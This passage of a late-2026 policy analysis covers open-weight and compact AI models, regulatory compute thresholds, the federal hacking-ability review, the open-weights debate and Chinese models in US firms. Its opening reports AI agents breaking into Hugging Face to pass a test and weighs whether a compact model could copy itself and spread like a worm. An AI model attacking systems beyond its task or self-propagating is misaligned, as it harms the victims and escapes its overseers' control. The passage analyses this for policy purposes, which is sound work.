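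For now, the compact models that could spread most easily are probably too weak to do so by themselves, and the models that might have the skill are too large to hide easily. That could change fairly soon. If compact models stay about a year behind frontier models, one could match the July agents' general ability in mid-2027, though probably not yet their hacking skill.

A downloaded copy also lacks the software and standing instructions that a developer uses in its own products. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, a model with these attacked systems outside its task less than a hundredth as often. Users can write similar instructions for a downloaded model, but nobody makes sure they do.

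A runaway compact model would still need a reason to spread. The July agents broke into Hugging Face to pass a test, and nothing in the investigation suggests that they wanted to survive the test. The more likely danger is that a person deliberately tells an agent to copy itself and then loses track of it, much as the people who wrote older computer worms did. Defenders could fight such an outbreak as they fight worms, by fixing the flaw it uses and cleaning infected machines, without switching off the model everywhere.

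### Whether open models helped the defenders

Open weights helped Hugging Face investigate the July attack, because it could use GLM-5.2 when commercial models refused its requests. Much of what the agents had sent was encrypted. Open-weight models, mainly GLM-5.2, deciphered most of it, according to Hugging Face's later technical account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

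This is good evidence that an open model can be useful in an emergency, because Hugging Face had no time to apply for permission and didn't need any. It is weaker evidence that defenders need open weights in general. METR's investigators had the same problem with OpenAI's filters when they began to analyse the transcripts, and OpenAI solved it by giving them GPT-5.6 Sol with those filters switched off. A provider that had vetted Hugging Face's security team beforehand could have done the same, although the stolen passwords would then have left Hugging Face's servers.

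Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it employs AI specialists and has the hardware to run a very large model. Its experience is weak evidence of whether a compact model would help an ordinary company. A reader asked under Hugging Face's announcement whether Qwen3.6-27B would be good enough to analyse such an attack. Another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers could run GLM-5.2 instead. Neither gave test results for the smaller model, and there don't seem to be any public ones.

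## How governments decide which models to regulate

Governments can decide which AI models are powerful enough to regulate by the compute used in training, the developer's revenue, the model's test results, or whether anyone can download the weights. The European Union, California and New York rely mainly on training compute, and the two states also consider the developer's revenue. The US federal government instead tests models' hacking ability and reportedly exempts open-weight models. Almost no compact model is subject to the strictest duties under any of these rules.

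### The European line at 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could fine developers from August 2026.

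The usual rule of thumb gives an estimate of that figure:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token, about two to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models, would take 6 × 30 billion × 36 trillion, or about 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly two-thirds of the EU's limit. A 40-billion-parameter model, about the largest that fits on one gaming card, would cross the limit only after training on 42 trillion tokens.

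Some much larger models also stay below the compute threshold, because the formula counts only the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active, so its training comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b probably took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, if its 2.1 million chip-hours ran at 40% of an H100's top speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second.

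A model above the compute line is only presumed to have the abilities the law is concerned with, and its developer can argue that it lacks them. The Commission can also designate a model below the line because of its test results or its reach, for example if it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A very popular compact model could in theory qualify through its reach.

Lighter duties apply at a much lower threshold. The European Commission's guidance generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce text, speech, images or video. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train, well above that threshold. Developers of such models must document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

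Open-source developers don't have to supply the documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. The exemption applies only if the model doesn't have systemic risk and its licence is truly free. Apache 2.0, which OpenAI uses for gpt-oss and Meta uses for Muse Glimmer, should qualify. Amazon's limits on reselling Ergo probably disqualify that model.

### Distillation, synthetic data and later changes

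Besides the main training run, the EU's count includes fine-tuning before release and the computing used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text produced by another model. This usually adds little. For example, if a teacher model with 55 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens for a student model, it uses about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, or about 1% of the EU's limit.

Training the teacher takes far more computing, and whether to count that computing is a harder question. The Act does not mention distillation by name. If regulators leave out the teacher's training, a student can inherit much of a frontier model's ability and stay far below the threshold. If they include it, every student of a frontier model starts above the threshold, even a tiny translation model. New York's legislature tried a compromise in the version of its RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025. A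 model distilled from a frontier model would have counted as a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

Under the Commission's rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 30-billion-parameter example, that threshold is 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Removing the model's refusals by fine-tuning it on a million tokens takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, some 12 million times fewer. The rule sensibly exempts a law firm that adapts a model to its own documents, but also anyone who removes the safeguards this way.

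### Adding revenue in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers of these models must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to New York's RAISE Act that brought it close to California's law.

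| Rule | Who is covered | Open-weight models | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Covered | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Covered | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, by similar compute and revenue tests | Covered | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
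| US federal review | Models with top hacking ability, by a classified test | Reportedly exempt | Voluntary, text unpublished |

Revenue is easy to check and shows which developers can afford lawyers and safety staff, but it is a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is. Anthropic spent ten times its revenue on computing in 2023, but because that revenue was only $41 million, it would have been exempt from California's fuller duties the following year. Apple has enormous revenue, but few would argue that its 3-billion-parameter summariser needs a plan for catastrophes. Requiring both high revenue and high compute excludes Apple's small model, but a well-funded start-up with few customers can still avoid the fuller duties.

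### What compute thresholds are good for

Developers can calculate a model's training compute before they buy any chips, so they know whether the law will apply before they build the model, and regulators don't need to agree on a test for dangerous models. A compute threshold also exempts small developers. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% efficiency, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million, so no university lab will cross the threshold by accident.

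The weakness of training compute as a measure is that it does not show what a model can do. Better data and methods get more ability from the same number of operations, and longer reasoning and better agent software can raise a model's ability after training ends. Compression also makes a model easier to run without changing the compute used to train it. When PrismML shrank Qwen3.6-27B to fit on a phone, far more people became able to run something like it in private.

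A fixed compute threshold can also become outdated. The best compact model of April 2026 scored about as high on Epoch AI's index as the best frontier model had a year earlier. If regulators set a threshold to catch dangerous abilities in frontier models, smaller models may later gain those abilities without crossing it.

Lowering the threshold would catch more of them, but it would also place a growing burden on people who pose no danger. Training with 10²⁴ operations costs only about $1.4 million by the same estimate. Even a very low threshold would do nothing about fake nude images or floods of propaganda, which need little ability. The RAND researcher's estimates suggest that ordinary uses of AI often take at least as much computing as those harms. Laws against the conduct itself, such as Britain's offence of adapting a model to make child abuse material, suit these cases better.

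Compute is still a sensible way to choose which models to examine, but it is a bad measure of how dangerous they are. The EU allows for this by letting developers contest the presumption that a model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk, and by letting the Commission examine models below the threshold.

### The secret federal test

The federal review selects models by their capabilities. President Trump signed the order behind it, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June, about two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Under the order, agencies must build a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

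Developers may ask the government whether a model they are working on is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners, and they can help choose those partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Coverage depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

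Officials finished the details in early August and discussed them with AI companies. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that only the closed American models most capable of hacking would go through the review. People familiar with the policy expected it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not SpaceX or Meta. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three unnamed people who said open-weight models were exempt.

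Almost everything known about the framework comes from such reports. The text was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that the text was still unpublished and that outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models the framework covers.

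Governments have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train for them, but hiding which models must be tested is harder to justify. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed hacking tests classified while publishing a simple screen, based on compute or capability, that officials update over time. That would restore the main advantage of a compute threshold, which is that companies know in advance whether their models must be tested.

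If "top in hacking ability" means top at the time, the test would also stop covering a model as capable as Mythos Preview once better models existed, even if hospitals had not yet repaired the software it could attack. A fixed threshold would not have this problem.

### How voluntary the review is

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including those inside the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at login, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide.

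Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and in July it received approval for a broad release. Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these events make the review voluntary in name only. The think tank often criticizes Trump, but the sequence of events supports its point, because a company that has just seen a competitor lose its two best models has a strong reason to cooperate. Executives also told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky if safety concerns came up later.

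The government's other arrangement applies to the companies that sign it. Six companies agreed in September to a one-page accord on internal controls and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they have since set themselves deadlines, including the end of December to hire an external auditor. The six include Meta and Nvidia, which both publish model weights, but not Amazon, which released Ergo on 1 December.

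Congress may replace some of this with law after the Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposed rewrite of one bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would override state AI laws only where they are weaker than the federal one, so stricter laws in California or New York would survive. Software companies are already lobbying over the new rules. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported on 2 December that the Business Software Alliance had asked lawmakers to keep open-weight models available because they lower costs.

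### Should open-weight models be exempt?

The June order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models. The exemption for open models comes from the unpublished framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports a clause under which nothing in the framework restricts open models "once they've been released". Read literally, that would allow testing before release, although every report says the government doesn't plan to do this.

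The main argument for the exemption is competition with China. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, said that an approval agency, "a DMV for AI", would create long queues and put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones that faced no such rules (see Fortune, 2026, for the dispute behind the remark). Delays could hurt open models in particular, since developers can download Chinese models such as Qwen or Kimi while they wait. Small developers may also lack the staff to negotiate with the National Security Agency. Open models were also less capable than the best closed ones when officials wrote the framework, as Dahlkamp and colleagues note.

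The review already selects models by ability, which weakens these arguments. They would be strong against testing every open model. Gemma 4 or Muse Glimmer would fall far below the threshold, so neither needs an exemption. An exemption benefits only open models good enough at hacking to qualify for review, and the weeks before release matter most for those models because the developer can't withdraw the weights afterwards.

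Meta may soon provide an example with Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights it has promised to release. The model's predecessor reached Meta's own "high risk" threshold before safeguards were applied. Under the reported exemption, the government would not review the new model even if it scored above the threshold.

Supporters can reply that a comparable Chinese model may already be available, so an American one would add little risk. This is a fair point about any model weaker than GLM-5.3, but it would no longer apply if an American company released the strongest open model in the world, as the administration wants.

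Some critics think the exemption could help China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, said the policy could give Chinese companies a boost. But ending the exemption would not bring those companies under review. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, pointed out that a voluntary American review was never going to cover Chinese models like Kimi K3 or Qwen.

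### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

The exemption followed a public argument among AI companies. On 24 July technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. Nvidia and Meta were among the early signatories, and PrismML and Hugging Face also signed. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not join.

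The letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to give start-ups and researchers more computing power. It argues that open weights let organisations match cheap models to routine work, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one provider. It also defends distillation as a normal technique, while accepting legal action against companies that unlawfully extract a closed model's abilities.

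On safety, the letter acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified copies are hard to trace. It responds that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws nobody would see in a closed system. Hugging Face's experience in July supports the claim about defenders, at least for a company with its own experts and servers.

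Within days Anthropic (2026) published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He denied ever asking for a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities a "public good". He also thinks that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not address the danger, because criminals who want a model for hacking or biological weapons are unlikely to be American businesses that obey the law. In his view, such a ban would mainly protect companies like his from competition.

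Amodei wants to require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and to fully exempt weaker models from start-ups and universities. He disagrees with the letter about who gains from wide access. He argues that in biology an attacker might quickly turn common materials into a dangerous virus, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. He slightly overstates the letter's view by writing as if it called the benefits of openness certain, when it says only that openness "may" be one of the most important paths to safety.

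Both sides have money at stake, because open models create customers for Nvidia's chips and compete with Anthropic's paid models. But the two sides disagree less in practice than their public argument suggests. Neither wants to restrict a model like Gemma 4, and the letter supports rigorous testing and "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". They disagree about whether government tests should be compulsory for the few open models near the frontier, and what should happen if a model fails. Amodei accepts that his proposal would have little effect on a determined developer abroad unless other countries adopted it, but he thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons.

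The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly argues that regulation should depend on capability and risk rather than openness alone. It adds that restrictions may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers.

### Chinese models in American companies

Much of the pressure in Washington to regulate models has more to do with who made them than with what they can do. On 20 November two Republican committee chairmen published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares these models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and later cost Congress $5 billion to remove. A model may be harder to remove, since a company can alter it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

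In their report, the chairmen say they want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. An order made public in October already keeps DeepSeek out of civilian agencies. The chairmen also want a national programme to build American open models, with public computing power and lawful access to American frontier models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

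The report is more convincing about dependence than about security. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds it vague on specific risks, since its warning that ordinary tests might miss a problem applies to any AI system. DoorDash, a delivery service the report examined, told the committees that it treats the models' outputs as untrusted, checks model files against cryptographic hashes and allows only safe file formats. Uren thinks the bigger danger is that American companies can't compete on price. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through hosted services.

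The committee also points to South Korea, where an attacker broke into several large banks in late September and early October. According to press reports it cites, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. This case supports Amodei's argument better than the chairmen's, because removing Qwen from Airbnb's customer service would not have protected those banks.

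The administration has considered a milder measure. According to a November Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times, the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The report cited three unnamed people, and it was unclear whether the plan would go ahead. Disclosure would be useful to customers if it also covered products like Cursor's Composer, which is built on a Kimi model but has a different name. It would also shame companies regardless of the precautions they take. Airbnb, for example, says it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them only through approved American service providers that keep its data separate and protected.

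Some companies may stop using Chinese models before any rule requires it. Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing them out because of geopolitical risk. On 24 November, a White House official restated the administration's "strong support" for open-weight models in general, according to HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington* (2026).

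### What export controls can still do

An export control requires a company to get government permission before it sends something abroad. This can work for a closed model because the company still decides who gets access, although the June directive to Anthropic shows how clumsy it can be. Once people in many countries have copied an open model, an export control can't get those copies back. Khawam argues that controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

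Blacklisting the developer doesn't achieve much either. Z.ai (also called Zhipu) is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to the firms on it. Z.ai still released GLM-5.3, and the listing doesn't stop anyone from downloading the weights.

Governments can still restrict the chips a developer needs to train a model before it has any weights to publish. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. The policy had wavered before then. Records published that month show that by May the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200. Amodei also wants action against large-scale distillation, because a developer that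 trains on the outputs of American models needs fewer chips.

Chip controls could slow the development of another model like Kimi K3, but they are much less likely to stop a compact model. At 40% efficiency, training the 30-billion-parameter model in the example above would take about 4.5 million H100 hours, or about three months on 2,000 H100s.
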